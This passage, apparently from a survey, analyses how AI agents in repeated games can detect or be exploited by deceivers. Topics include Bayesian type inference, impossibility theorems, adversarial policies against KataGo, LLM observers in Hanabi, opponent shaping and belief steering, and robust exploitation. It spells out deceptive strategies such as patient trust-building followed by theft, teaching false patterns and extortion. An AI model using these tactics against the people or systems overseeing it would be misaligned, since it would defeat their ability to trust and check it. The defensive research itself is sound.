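Take again the observer that expects friendly agents to share in 80% of encounters and hostile ones in 20%. This time it meets a stranger of neither type, which shares at random 60% of the time. Each act of sharing multiplies the odds that the stranger is friendly by 4, and each refusal divides them by 4. If the stranger's record matches its 60% rate, the observer's belief develops like this:

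| Encounters | Shared | Refused | Belief that the stranger is friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.996 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.999999 |

More evidence makes the observer surer, but it still expects the stranger to share 80% of the time. If encounters are independent, the logarithm of the odds between two types grows in each encounter by an average of

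$$\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a\mid\theta_1)}{P(a\mid\theta_2)}=D(P\,\|\,\theta_2)-D(P\,\|\,\theta_1)$$

where $P(a)$ is the true probability of action $a$ and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Belief therefore moves to whichever type is closer to the truth, even if neither is close. Here the divergence is 0.10 for the friendly type and 0.38 for the hostile one.

A stranger that shares exactly half the time is equally far from both types, so the observer's belief never settles. Even so, after 100 encounters the observer is at least 94% sure of one type or the other in 92% of cases, and chance determines which type it favours.

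A deceiver can do more damage by matching the friendly type's average rate of sharing. Suppose it shares in four encounters worth 1 each and refuses in a fifth worth 20. It has shared 80% of the time, and the observer now gives the friendly type a probability of 0.98. The observer expected to receive about 19 of the 24 units at stake and got 4. Its list has no type whose behaviour depends on the stakes, so it counts a refusal to share 20 units the same as a refusal to share 1.

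### What correct prediction requires

In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer proved that players can learn to predict each other without knowing each other's strategies at the start. Their players repeat one game forever, see every move, know their own payoffs and respond optimally to their beliefs. If each player's prior gives the other's actual strategy some positive probability (a "grain of truth"), the players' predictions approach the true probabilities. Their play also comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

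A defender can give the true model of the other agent a very small prior probability and still predict well over a long interaction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites a standard bound on a Bayesian predictor's total error over the interaction, which is proportional to $\log(1/w)$, where $w$ is the prior probability of the truth. Reducing $w$ from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the bound. This gives a defender a strong reason to include unlikely deceivers among the models it considers.

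But correct prediction doesn't necessarily reveal the other agent's type. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) extends the theorem to games whose state changes, provided that the other agent keeps one type throughout. Its example has two types that both cooperate after cooperation. After a defection, one type starts defecting forever with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If an agent considers both types equally likely, and its first defection sets off permanent defection, it gives the second type a probability of 0.83. That belief never changes, because both types now act identically. The agent can then predict every later move without knowing which type its partner is.

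A correct list of types does not guarantee good results either. In experiments with 78 simple games, Albrecht and colleagues gave an agent ten possible types for the other player, including the true one. The agent often identified the true type within three to five rounds. Its initial probabilities still affected how much it earned in the long run, because they influenced its first moves and the other player adapted to those moves.

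### Why good predictors can defeat each other

No prediction rule works against every opponent. Suppose a deceiver knows the defender's rule and can go left or right. It goes left whenever the rule gives left a probability of one half or less, and right otherwise, so the rule's probability is wrong by at least one half in every round. A player therefore has to limit the strategies it considers, and *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) examines how far it can get by doing so.

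A defender might therefore settle for predicting any opponent in some broad class, such as all strategies below a certain complexity. Nachbar shows that this plan can fail when both players use it. The result applies to classes that are defined the same way for both players, include simple variations such as swapping two actions, and include a deterministic version of any randomised strategy. In many games, no beliefs allow both players to predict every strategy in such a class and also find their best responses within it. This is true when neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any alternative) and both care little enough about the future. In some games, such as matching pennies, it is true however patient the players are.

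In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ. For any deterministic strategy A might use, the class contains a strategy for B that always shows the opposite. If A could learn to predict that strategy, it would change its moves and start winning, so A's original strategy was not a best response.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, let the players hold any beliefs and learn in any way, but assume that neither knows the other's exact payoffs, which are drawn once at random from a continuous range. In their version of matching pennies, if A expects tails, it plays tails for certain. If B predicts well, it foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomises.

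A perfectly rational player randomises only if both actions seem exactly equally good. Suppose B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127. B would randomise only if B's values for the treats made both actions seem equally good at exactly that probability, and the chance of this is zero. At least one player therefore keeps making substantial prediction errors.

Deceivers and defenders often play games of this kind, since each gains by outguessing the other. If a defender always acts on its best prediction, the deceiver can predict what it will do. The defender can protect itself by giving up some optimality. In the game with treats, A can work out from its own payoffs how often to play heads so that it earns the same average whatever B does. This minimax policy requires no model of B.

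Later work avoids these results by changing their assumptions. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that players need to predict only what a rational opponent might do. If both players gain only when their choices differ, an opponent that always copies the other hurts itself too, so a rational player can ignore that possibility. This makes learning possible in many coordination games, but it doesn't help in matching pennies, where the troublesome opponent profits from the other player's mistakes, as a deceiver does.

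*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. The construction uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The oracle can answer at random when a definite answer would contradict itself. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to the class because some of its random strategies have no deterministic counterpart. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because payoffs can't take arbitrary real values and because the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value.

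A computer can approximate these strategies ever more closely, but it can't in general calculate how close an approximation is. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), an earlier version of the work, describes the solution as "purely theoretical", so a defender can't yet use it as a list of types.

Players can also reach an equilibrium without modelling one another's goals. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reviews work by Hart and Mas-Colell on learners that see others' moves but know only their own payoffs. A fixed learning rule that uses only the last round can't reliably reach a pure equilibrium (one without randomisation) in every game that has one. A rule that uses the last two rounds and sometimes acts at random can. This guarantee only covers where play ends up, so a deceiver might still achieve its goal before play settles.

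### The same actions from different goals

Even a perfect record of an agent's behaviour may not reveal what it wants, because different combinations of goals and decision rules can produce the same behaviour.

Under the exponential rule used earlier, an agent's choices depend only on the ratio of each action's value to the agent's temperature. The three agents below all share the resource 80% of the time. The last column shows what each does when offered 5 extra units to keep it.

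| Extra value the agent places on sharing | Temperature | Normally shares | Shares when offered 5 to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1 | 80% | 3% |
| 13.9 | 10 | 80% | 71% |
| −1.39 | −1 | 80% | Almost always |

The first agent cares slightly about sharing and makes few mistakes, while the second cares a great deal but acts erratically. The third would prefer to keep the resource but tends to choose whatever it values less. Although that behaviour is strange, an observer can't rule it out from the ordinary record and needs some other reason to reject it, such as knowledge of how the agent was built.

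The deceiver's patience creates a more realistic problem. Suppose a deceiver loses 1 point each time it shares, and sharing for nine rounds earns it enough trust to steal 20 points in the tenth. If it values a point in each round at 0.9 times a point in the round before, the theft is worth 7.7 points at the start and the sharing loses it 6.1, so it waits to steal. With a factor of 0.8, the theft is worth only 2.7 points and the sharing loses it 4.3, so it doesn't wait.

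An observer that assumes a discount factor of 0.8 takes the first act of sharing as proof of honesty, because none of the deceivers it considers would start by sharing. If it also considers a patient deceiver, nine rounds of sharing don't help it tell that deceiver from an honest agent, since both would share every time. If the observer initially gives the two equal probabilities, they are still equal just before the theft.

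An observer can sometimes tell an honest agent from a deceptive one by changing the situation. Starace and colleagues describe a similar test for beliefs, proposed by Ward and colleagues. On this definition, an agent believes something if it acts as though it has observed it to be true, and would act differently if it observed it to be false. If it would act the same either way, its behaviour can't reveal the belief. A defender could likewise give the other agent an early chance to steal something small. But a patient deceiver that recognised the test would turn down the small gain to protect a larger one later.

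### When a wrong list still leads to good decisions

A defender can sometimes succeed with a wrong model of the other agent. Albrecht and colleagues describe an agent that completes its task as soon as it makes the same move as its partner. The partner alternates between left and right, starting with left. The agent considers two types of partner, both wrong. One always goes right, and the other repeats left, right, right. The partner's first move rules out the first type, and the remaining type correctly predicts the second move. The agent therefore succeeds by the second round, even though each type's predictions are wrong about half the time.

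If the agent's only hypothesis is a partner that alternates right, left, right, left, it chooses the wrong move every time and never succeeds. Albrecht and colleagues call such a list of hypotheses critical. An agent with a critical list can get stuck believing that its actions could complete the task when only other actions would. The level 2 receiver in the ultimatum game made a similar mistake when it took a threshold sender for a random one and stopped refusing offers.

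Albrecht and colleagues define when a wrong list of types is good enough by comparing the agent that uses it with an ideal agent that knows every type. They look for a probabilistic bisimulation, a way of grouping situations so that both agents move between the groups with the same probabilities. If one exists, the agent with the wrong list is as likely as the ideal agent to finish its task within any given time. Software can check this condition, but only with the partner's true type, which a defender facing a stranger doesn't have. The guarantee also doesn't limit how much the agent loses to a deceiver before it finishes the task.

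They also suggest the more practical safeguard of adding to the list a model that learns the partner's behaviour from scratch. If this model eventually predicts the partner correctly, the list can't stay critical, but the defender has to survive long enough for the model to learn.

### Testing one hypothesis at a time

Albrecht and colleagues call posterior probabilities "no measure of truth". Their statistical test, like those in the ℵ-IPOMDP, checks a single hypothesis during the interaction without comparing it with others.

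1. After each move, the agent records the partner's action and draws a simulated action from its hypothesis, given the real history so far.
2. It scores how well the real and simulated sequences fit the hypothesis.
3. It draws more simulated sequences to learn how much such scores vary by chance.
4. It rejects the hypothesis if the real score would be very unlikely under it.

One of their scores is the probability of the action taken divided by the probability of the most likely action. The table shows this score for a short interaction from their paper, in which the partner has three possible actions.

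| Step | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Action taken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The average score is 0.47. A correct hypothesis would average 0.81 and would score 0.47 or less only about once in 300 interactions. The agent therefore has good reason to reject the hypothesis after five moves, although each of those moves was possible under it.

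In simulations with partners that ignored the agent's actions, the test was often close to 100% accurate. It did poorly when it compared only the overall frequency of each action, because the partners' frequencies evened out over time. Combining that comparison with other scores fixed this, although one combination needed much more evidence when there were many possible actions.

When partners adapted, the test usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones. The agent saw only the reactions that its own choices provoked, so the test couldn't detect errors in a hypothesis about reactions that never occurred. The test was more accurate when the agent acted at random, because this provoked a wider range of responses.

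A defender's model of a patient deceiver as honest can pass every test until the deceiver first has a tempting enough opportunity to betray it. Random probing may never create such an opportunity.

### Strong networks and unfamiliar opponents

Trained networks can also fail when an opponent behaves unlike those they learned from. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned contests such as running past a blocker. The researchers kept the victim's policy fixed and used reinforcement learning to train an opponent that could not inspect the victim's network. The opponent learned to collapse and move its limbs in ways that made the runner fall over, rather than learning to block well.

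The victim had been losing because of this opponent's unfamiliar movements, and it did much better when Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from it. Further training against the same opponent also helped, but they could then train a new opponent that beat the improved victim.

The same approach works against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. In 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although amateur players could beat the attacker. The attacker's most effective strategy leads KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. People can also learn the strategy and use it to beat KataGo.

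Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in 2024. They used a version of KataGo trained on positions from the attack, trained another through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and replaced the usual type of network with a different one. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

None of these victims had an explicit theory of mind. They had no list of possible opponent types and did not try to infer an opponent's beliefs or goals. KataGo planned ahead as if its opponent would choose moves much as it would, but its main mistake was misjudging the board. The attacks therefore don't measure how well an agent with theory of mind would resist deception.

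Like the self-interested agent in the coverage task, a deceiver can practise against a fixed defender until it finds behaviour that the defender misreads. A network that infers types from behaviour is also vulnerable to this attack. Adding one discovered deceiver to the defender's training or list of types may protect it from that deceiver but not from close variants.

### Why accuracy is a poor certificate

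A designer might try to avoid such failures by trusting an agent's inferences only if they are accurate enough. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, explain why no single level of accuracy is enough. Suppose acting on a correct belief earns 1, acting on a wrong one costs $c$, and doing nothing earns 0. Acting pays only if accuracy exceeds

$$a^*=\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a mistake loses as much reward as a correct action gains, the agent must be right more than 50% of the time to gain reward on average. If a mistake loses nine times as much, the agent must be right more than 90% of the time.

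Accuracy also doesn't measure whether errors happen together. Suppose two observers are each right 80% of the time, and their team fails only if both are wrong. The team fails 4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 20% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. If a single mistake is enough for the team to fail, shared errors instead reduce the failure rate from 36% to 20%. Beaumaster and Schrater prove that when the effects of wrong beliefs depend on one another and acting on those beliefs can do harm, no rule based on accuracy alone is right for every system.

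The experiment used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions, so the same hint could lead one player to play a card and another to keep it. Language models read the opening moves and inferred each player's convention. The table covers players who had already received a hint, since their responses gave the models some evidence. Three copies of the same model judged each player, except in the mixed teams.

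| Observers | Accuracy of each | All three wrong | All three wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.6% | 15.8% | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Three different Claude models | 82.6% | 7.5% | 0.5% |

Three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent observers. The mixed teams were less accurate on average, but their members were less likely to be wrong at the same time. A defender that asks several copies of one model whether a stranger is honest may therefore get little more protection than it would from asking one.

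An accuracy threshold can also rule out useful systems. In another task, a coordinator assigned workers whose preferences were hidden. Simple classifiers identified the preferences only 42% to 53% of the time, when the threshold was at least 65%. Acting on their inferences still beat doing nothing in 33 of 35 cases, because fewer than 0.4% of their errors were of the harmful kind.

Beaumaster and Schrater propose estimating the benefit of the whole system instead. They insert wrong beliefs into a simulation, singly and in pairs, and measure the effect on the team's score. They then combine these effects with how often the system makes each error:

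$$\hat B=b_0+\sum_u q_u c_u+\sum_{u<v}q_{uv}I_{uv}$$

Here $b_0$ is the benefit when every belief is right, $q_u$ is the probability that belief $u$ is wrong, and $c_u$ is the resulting change in benefit. For each pair of beliefs, $q_{uv}$ is the probability that both are wrong and $I_{uv}$ is the additional effect of the two errors together. The agent acts on its inferences only if $\hat B$ is positive. Over 20 random splits of the language-model data, this rule never approved a clearly harmful system, while an accuracy threshold approved about three per split. However, the rule also rejected some useful systems, and the formula leaves out interactions among three or more errors.

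The harm done by false alarms and missed deceivers matters in the same way. Beaumaster and Schrater examine data from the negotiation game Diplomacy, in which players judged whether messages were lies. The players judged 91.4% of messages correctly, but they would have scored 94.9% by trusting every message, because lies were rare. Acting on their suspicions would be better than trusting every message only if believing a lie did more than six times as much harm as a false accusation. Those figures imply that, in every 1,000 messages, the players caught six or seven of the 51 lies and wrongly doubted about 42 honest messages.

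The Hanabi and worker tasks contained no deceivers, so their error rates came from ordinary behaviour. A deceiver could create the situations that every observer misreads, which would make $q_{uv}$ much larger than in the test data. To certify a defence against deception, a designer would have to measure these errors while an opponent was trying to cause them.

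## When the other agent adapts to being modelled

An opponent can cause such errors by changing its behaviour once it knows that the defender is modelling it. Most of the defences described so far assume that the other agent's type does not change. The ℵ-IPOMDP relies on this assumption when it permanently rules out a type.

Sometimes the opponent changes only because it is also learning, which keeps the defender's model slightly out of date even without any deception. A deceptive opponent can behave like a different type of agent until the defender learns the wrong model, then exploit the defender's response. The computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm named this the "get taught and exploited" problem. An opponent can also steer the defender's learning, even if the defender's predictions are accurate throughout, by making some responses succeed and others fail until the defender settles on a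 policy that benefits the opponent.

Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. A defender that gives more weight to recent behaviour tracks an honest agent more accurately as it learns, but a deceiver can then mislead it in fewer moves.

### What a false lesson costs the teacher

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A deceiver plays rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each, for 50 rounds. A defender that has noticed the pattern plays paper, which wins 60% of the time and loses 20%, so it earns 0.4 points a round on average. If the defender plays paper in all 50 rounds, the deceiver loses an average of 20 points while teaching it the pattern.

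The deceiver then switches to scissors and wins every round until the defender stops playing paper. Suppose the defender counts all past moves equally and had seen 30 rocks, 10 papers and 10 scissors before the switch. After ten more scissors, rock looks as good as paper, and the defender changes to rock soon afterwards. By then the deceiver has won back only about half of its earlier net loss.

A deceiver gains more from teaching the defender a misleading pattern when it gives up little reward while teaching it. If the defender watches for 50 rounds before it starts to exploit the pattern, the deceiver can teach it during those rounds without being exploited. The deceiver also loses little if the defender learns from low-stakes rounds and applies the model to high-stakes ones. Teaching also benefits the deceiver if the defender stops updating its model.

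A deceiver that knows the defender's exact rule does not need to teach it a false pattern first. It can work out the defender's next move from the same counts of past moves that the defender uses, then play whatever beats it. The defender loses every round, even though its counts are always correct.

### Steering another agent's learning

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced opponent shaping with a method called LOLA. LOLA targets a naive learner, which treats other agents as a fixed part of its environment and updates its policy to raise its own reward. An agent that knows this can calculate the naive learner's next update and choose its own policy partly to change that update.

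Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected total rewards. A naive agent 2 changes its parameters by $\eta\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$, where $\eta$ is its learning rate. Agent 1 anticipates this and updates its own parameters as follows:

$$\theta_1\leftarrow\theta_1+\delta\Big[\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2\Big]$$

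The first term in the brackets is ordinary learning, in which agent 1 moves towards higher reward given agent 2's current policy. The second, the shaping term, is the product of two quantities: how much agent 1 would gain if agent 2's policy shifted, and how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the direction of agent 2's next learning step. The step size $\delta$ scales both terms.

For example, suppose agent 1 would directly lose 1 point for each unit by which it returned favours more often, so an ordinary learner would return fewer. Each unit would also strengthen agent 2's incentive to cooperate by 4, and agent 1 gains 3 points for each unit by which agent 2 becomes more cooperative. If $\eta$ is 0.1, the shaping term is 3 × 4 × 0.1 = 1.2, which outweighs the direct loss, so agent 1 returns more favours. If agent 2 actually learns at half that rate, the benefit is only 0.6, and agent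 1 loses more than it gains by returning them.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. Two naive learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.99 each. Two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, and averaged −1.04. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, it got −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, so both did better than a pair of naive learners, although the LOLA agent gained more.

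The original method uses the opponent's actual parameters, which a real opponent would hide. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating them from observed actions, in a game where two players collect coins and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Pairs of LOLA agents with full access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. With estimated parameters, they did so about 60% of the time.

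LOLA also assumes that the opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) explains that such agents push ahead because they expect their opponent to comply, which can drive them away from good outcomes. Reasoning one layer further did not help in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that assumed its opponent used LOLA got −1.17 against a LOLA agent, slightly less than the −1.04 it would have got by using LOLA. But Foerster and colleagues tested only opponents that improve by small steps, and note that a wider search might find ways to exploit LOLA.

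### Cooperation or exploitation

Shaping can help or harm the agent whose learning it changes. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) shows both effects with two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, that play simple games in episodes of 20 rounds. One copy, the naive learner, updates its parameters after every episode. The other, the shaper, updates only after every five episodes, so its reward includes the effects of its play on several of the naive learner's updates. The shaper sees only the latest moves and a count of earlier outcomes, not the naive learner's parameters.

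Scores in the table below are averages per round after training. In chicken, going straight beats an opponent that swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. In stag hunt, hunting stag gives the highest score, but only if both players do it. Hunting hare is safer.

| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
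| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with the shaper's highest payoff for mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The shaper's payoffs largely explain the difference. In stag hunt it earns most when its partner also does well, whereas in matching pennies one player's gain is the other's loss, so the shaper can gain only by exploiting its opponent. Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs can leave it open to exploitation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues did this in the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper ended up cooperating while its opponent defected.

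In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the opponent kept cooperating even though it could have raised its score from 0.10 to about 1 by defecting. The shaper cut its own cooperation sharply at first, held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it to almost nothing. By then the opponent had probably become so used to cooperating that it rarely tried defecting. Garcia Segura and colleagues used one small model and games with two moves, so a larger model that could discuss its suspicions might resist better, or might shape others more effectively.

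In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome also depends on whether the partner can shape the agent in return. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a neural network to act as a learning rule that updates an agent's policy after each match, using the agent's own experience. They trained it only to maximise the agent's reward over a lifetime of matches, with no reward for shaping. Against a naive learner, the agent ended up cooperating in 16% of rounds and its opponent in 93%. When two copies played each other, both cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds.

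To check whether this was shaping, Lee and colleagues replayed each lifetime with the agent using its final policy from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation had depended on how the agent's policy changed, not just on the agent's final policy. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) also reports that agents extort naive learners and cooperate with other shapers, even though they don't know which kind they face.

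*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) traces how one leads to the other. Its agents remember the whole game and can adapt during play without changing their parameters. The experiment had three stages.

1. The researchers trained an agent against many random strategies in the prisoner's dilemma. It learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best response.
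2. They froze this agent and trained another against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means cooperating just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other side while keeping most of the gain.
3. They trained two extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

The second stage exposes a weakness in theory of mind as a defence. This agent was exploitable because it inferred what its opponent was doing and played the best response, which is what most of the defenders in earlier sections try to do. The extortionist behaved so that the best response to its real behaviour favoured the extortionist, and therefore didn't need to give the agent a false belief.

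Weis and colleagues obtained the same cooperation in a single training run, in which each agent played half its games against random strategies and half against another learner. Agents trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection. Agents also ended in mutual defection when the researchers told them whom they were playing, because they no longer had to infer it. If the third stage is the right explanation, these agents cooperate because each can punish and reward the other's adaptation. This would not protect a defender that can adapt to its opponent but cannot shape how the opponent adapts.

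### Steering beliefs

A deceiver can apply the same method to an observer's beliefs. If the observer updates by Bayes' rule, the deceiver can predict that update and use it in place of the naive learning step in LOLA. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) trains agents in hidden-role games this way. The agent estimates what each observer believes about its role and calculates how its next few actions would change those beliefs. It then adjusts its policy to move them towards the beliefs that a second network predicts will bring the most reward. This is close to teaching a false model, except that the agent can also reveal its role to allies when that increases its reward.

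In a version of *Avalon*, agents trained this way won 42% of games when they looked three moves ahead, compared with 34% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Those that estimated each observer's point of view separately won 56%, although they looked only one move ahead. The fixed reward for deception that Aitchison and colleagues proposed lowered the win rate to 24%. At every step, a spy with that reward avoids looking like a spy, even when revealing itself would win the game.

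Looking further ahead did not always help. In *Rescue the General*, the win rate was 21% when looking three moves ahead, with a large margin of error, and 7% when looking five ahead, compared with 10% without shaping. Sane and colleagues prove that mistakes about what an observer has seen add up with every extra move, and show that the calculation is most reliable while the observer is still undecided. A defender may therefore be easiest to steer early in an encounter, when it has little evidence. The observers in these experiments trained alongside the agent, so the results don't show how well it would mislead an observer it hadn't trained with.

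### Imagining how the opponent will improve

A defender can try to stay ahead of an opponent that learns. In *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), an agent predicts what its opponent will learn next.

1. Before the test, the agent practises against many opponents. It learns a model of how the game responds to each player's moves and another that predicts the opponent's actions.
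2. During play, it keeps adjusting this fitted model to the opponent's real actions.
3. It searches the simulated game for the opponent's best responses to its own policy. It trains a copy of the fitted model to choose them, which gives a picture of the opponent after it has improved.
4. It repeats the third step from that copy, to imagine an opponent that has adapted to the agent's own adaptation.
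5. It weights these models by how well each predicts the opponent's recent actions, and responds to the weighted mixture.

The agent therefore considers several depths of mentalising at once and doesn't have to know which learning method its opponent uses. Yu and colleagues tested the agent in two zero-sum games. In one, two players move among three landmarks, and the agent has the weaker position. In the other, the agent is a goalkeeper facing a single shooter. Some opponents had a fixed policy, some kept learning, and others also predicted the agent's actions. PPO is an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, and Meta-MAPG was the best of the rival methods built for adaptation.

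| Game and opponent | PPO | LOLA | Meta-MAPG | Imagined opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, fixed | −13.3 | −22.5 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Landmarks, learning | −18.4 | −20.5 | −5.8 | −1.7 |
| Landmarks, predicting | −20.5 | −21.6 | −6.1 | −2.8 |
| Goalkeeper, fixed | 41% | 33% | 44% | 60% |
| Goalkeeper, learning | 22% | 25% | 37% | 51% |
| Goalkeeper, predicting | 26% | 18% | 31% | 64% |

The landmark rows give scores and the goalkeeper rows give win rates. With only the fitted model, the agent did about as well against fixed opponents but worse against the others, so imagining the opponent's improvement helps when the opponent does improve. Two or three models were enough, because each additional model inherits the errors of the earlier ones. Even when the agent played well, the weights did not always settle on the model that matched the opponent's true reasoning depth, so they are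 useful for predicting actions but a poor guide to how the opponent thinks.

None of these opponents tried to mislead the agent, but a patient deceiver could manipulate the weights. An old impression outlasts the actions that caused it, even though the published formulas use only the last ten actions and give the most recent ones the most influence. This happens because the agent starts each new calculation from its average verdict over those ten actions.

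Suppose the agent starts with equal weights on two models. The first makes each of the deceiver's teaching moves four times as likely as the second does, and the second makes each of its later, revealing moves four times as likely as the first does. After 20 teaching moves, the deceiver could make about 15 revealing moves before the weights were equal again. A deceiver could also corrupt the fitted model, since the agent trains that model on real actions and builds every imagined opponent from it. If the deceiver makes harmless teaching moves while little is at stake, the agent has no reason to discount them.

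### Limiting what a false model can cost

Since a defender can't always tell behaviour meant to mislead it from honest behaviour, it can limit in advance how much it will lose if its model is wrong. Against the earlier opponent that seems to play 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, always playing paper earns an average of 0.4 a round if the model is right and loses 1 a round if the opponent switches to scissors. A defender that plays paper with probability $p$, and otherwise picks one of the three moves at random, earns an average of $0.4p$ a round in the first case and loses an average of $p$ in the second.

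Changing $p$ changes the size of the bet, but the defender always risks 1 for every 0.4 it hopes to win. The bet is therefore worth making only if the defender is more than 71% sure that the opponent will keep to the pattern and not switch to scissors.

A better hedge is to play rock one third of the time and paper two thirds. This earns an average of 0.27 a round against the expected pattern and, because rock beats scissors, never loses more than 0.33 a round on average. With the random hedge, a defender that accepts the same maximum loss earns only 0.13.

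Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, find such hedges systematically. Their restricted Nash response is the defender's best strategy in a modified game where the opponent must follow the defender's model with probability $q$ and otherwise may play whatever hurts the defender most. The defender sets $q$ according to its confidence in the model. For rock-paper-scissors, this gives the following strategies.

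| Confidence in the model, $q$ | Defender's strategy | Earns if the model is right | Most it can lose per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.56 | Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 0.56 to 0.83 | Rock one third, paper two thirds | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Above 0.83 | Always paper | 0.40 | 1 |

Searching directly for the most profitable strategy within a chosen loss limit takes too much computation in all but small games. Johanson and colleagues' modified game is of the same kind as the original, so existing methods for large games can solve it. In two-player Texas Hold'em poker, their strategies were far more robust than best responses and still exploited the opponent's suspected habits.

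This method limits the damage from a wrong model, whether the error comes from deception or honest change. But the limit applies to each round, so a defender that risks 0.33 a round could still lose 33 points over 100 rounds. And if the defender raises $q$ as evidence accumulates, a deceiver can supply that evidence.

### Betting only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm limit the total loss instead. They call exploitation safe if the defender's expected payoff over the whole repeated game never falls below what the minimax policy would guarantee. The defender keeps a running balance that starts at zero. In each round, it may use any strategy whose worst-case expected payoff falls short of the guaranteed amount for that round by no more than the balance. It then calculates the strategy's expected payoff against the opponent's actual move, subtracts the guaranteed amount,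 and adds the result to the balance.

The account must use this average, not the points won or lost. A player that moves at random in rock-paper-scissors will often be ahead by luck. If it bet those winnings whenever it was ahead and played safe whenever it was behind, a clever opponent could push its expected total below zero.

Safe exploitation is possible only if the opponent can make what Ganzfried and Sandholm call a gift, a move or strategy that earns less than the opponent could get against one of the defender's equilibrium strategies. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. Random play earns 0 on average against every opponent, even one that always chooses rock, so the defender never builds up winnings it can safely risk and must keep playing at random. This prevents a deceiver from luring the defender into a losing strategy, but it also prevents the defender from exploiting an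 opponent that really does favour rock.

If the game also has a fourth move, "forfeit", which loses 1 point to anything, the opponent can raise the account to 1 by forfeiting once. The defender can then risk playing paper for a round, because if the opponent plays scissors, the defender loses only the point it had already received. A deceiver could still use gifts as bait, but it would have to give away at least as much as it could expect to win back.

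### Why the guarantees weaken in other games

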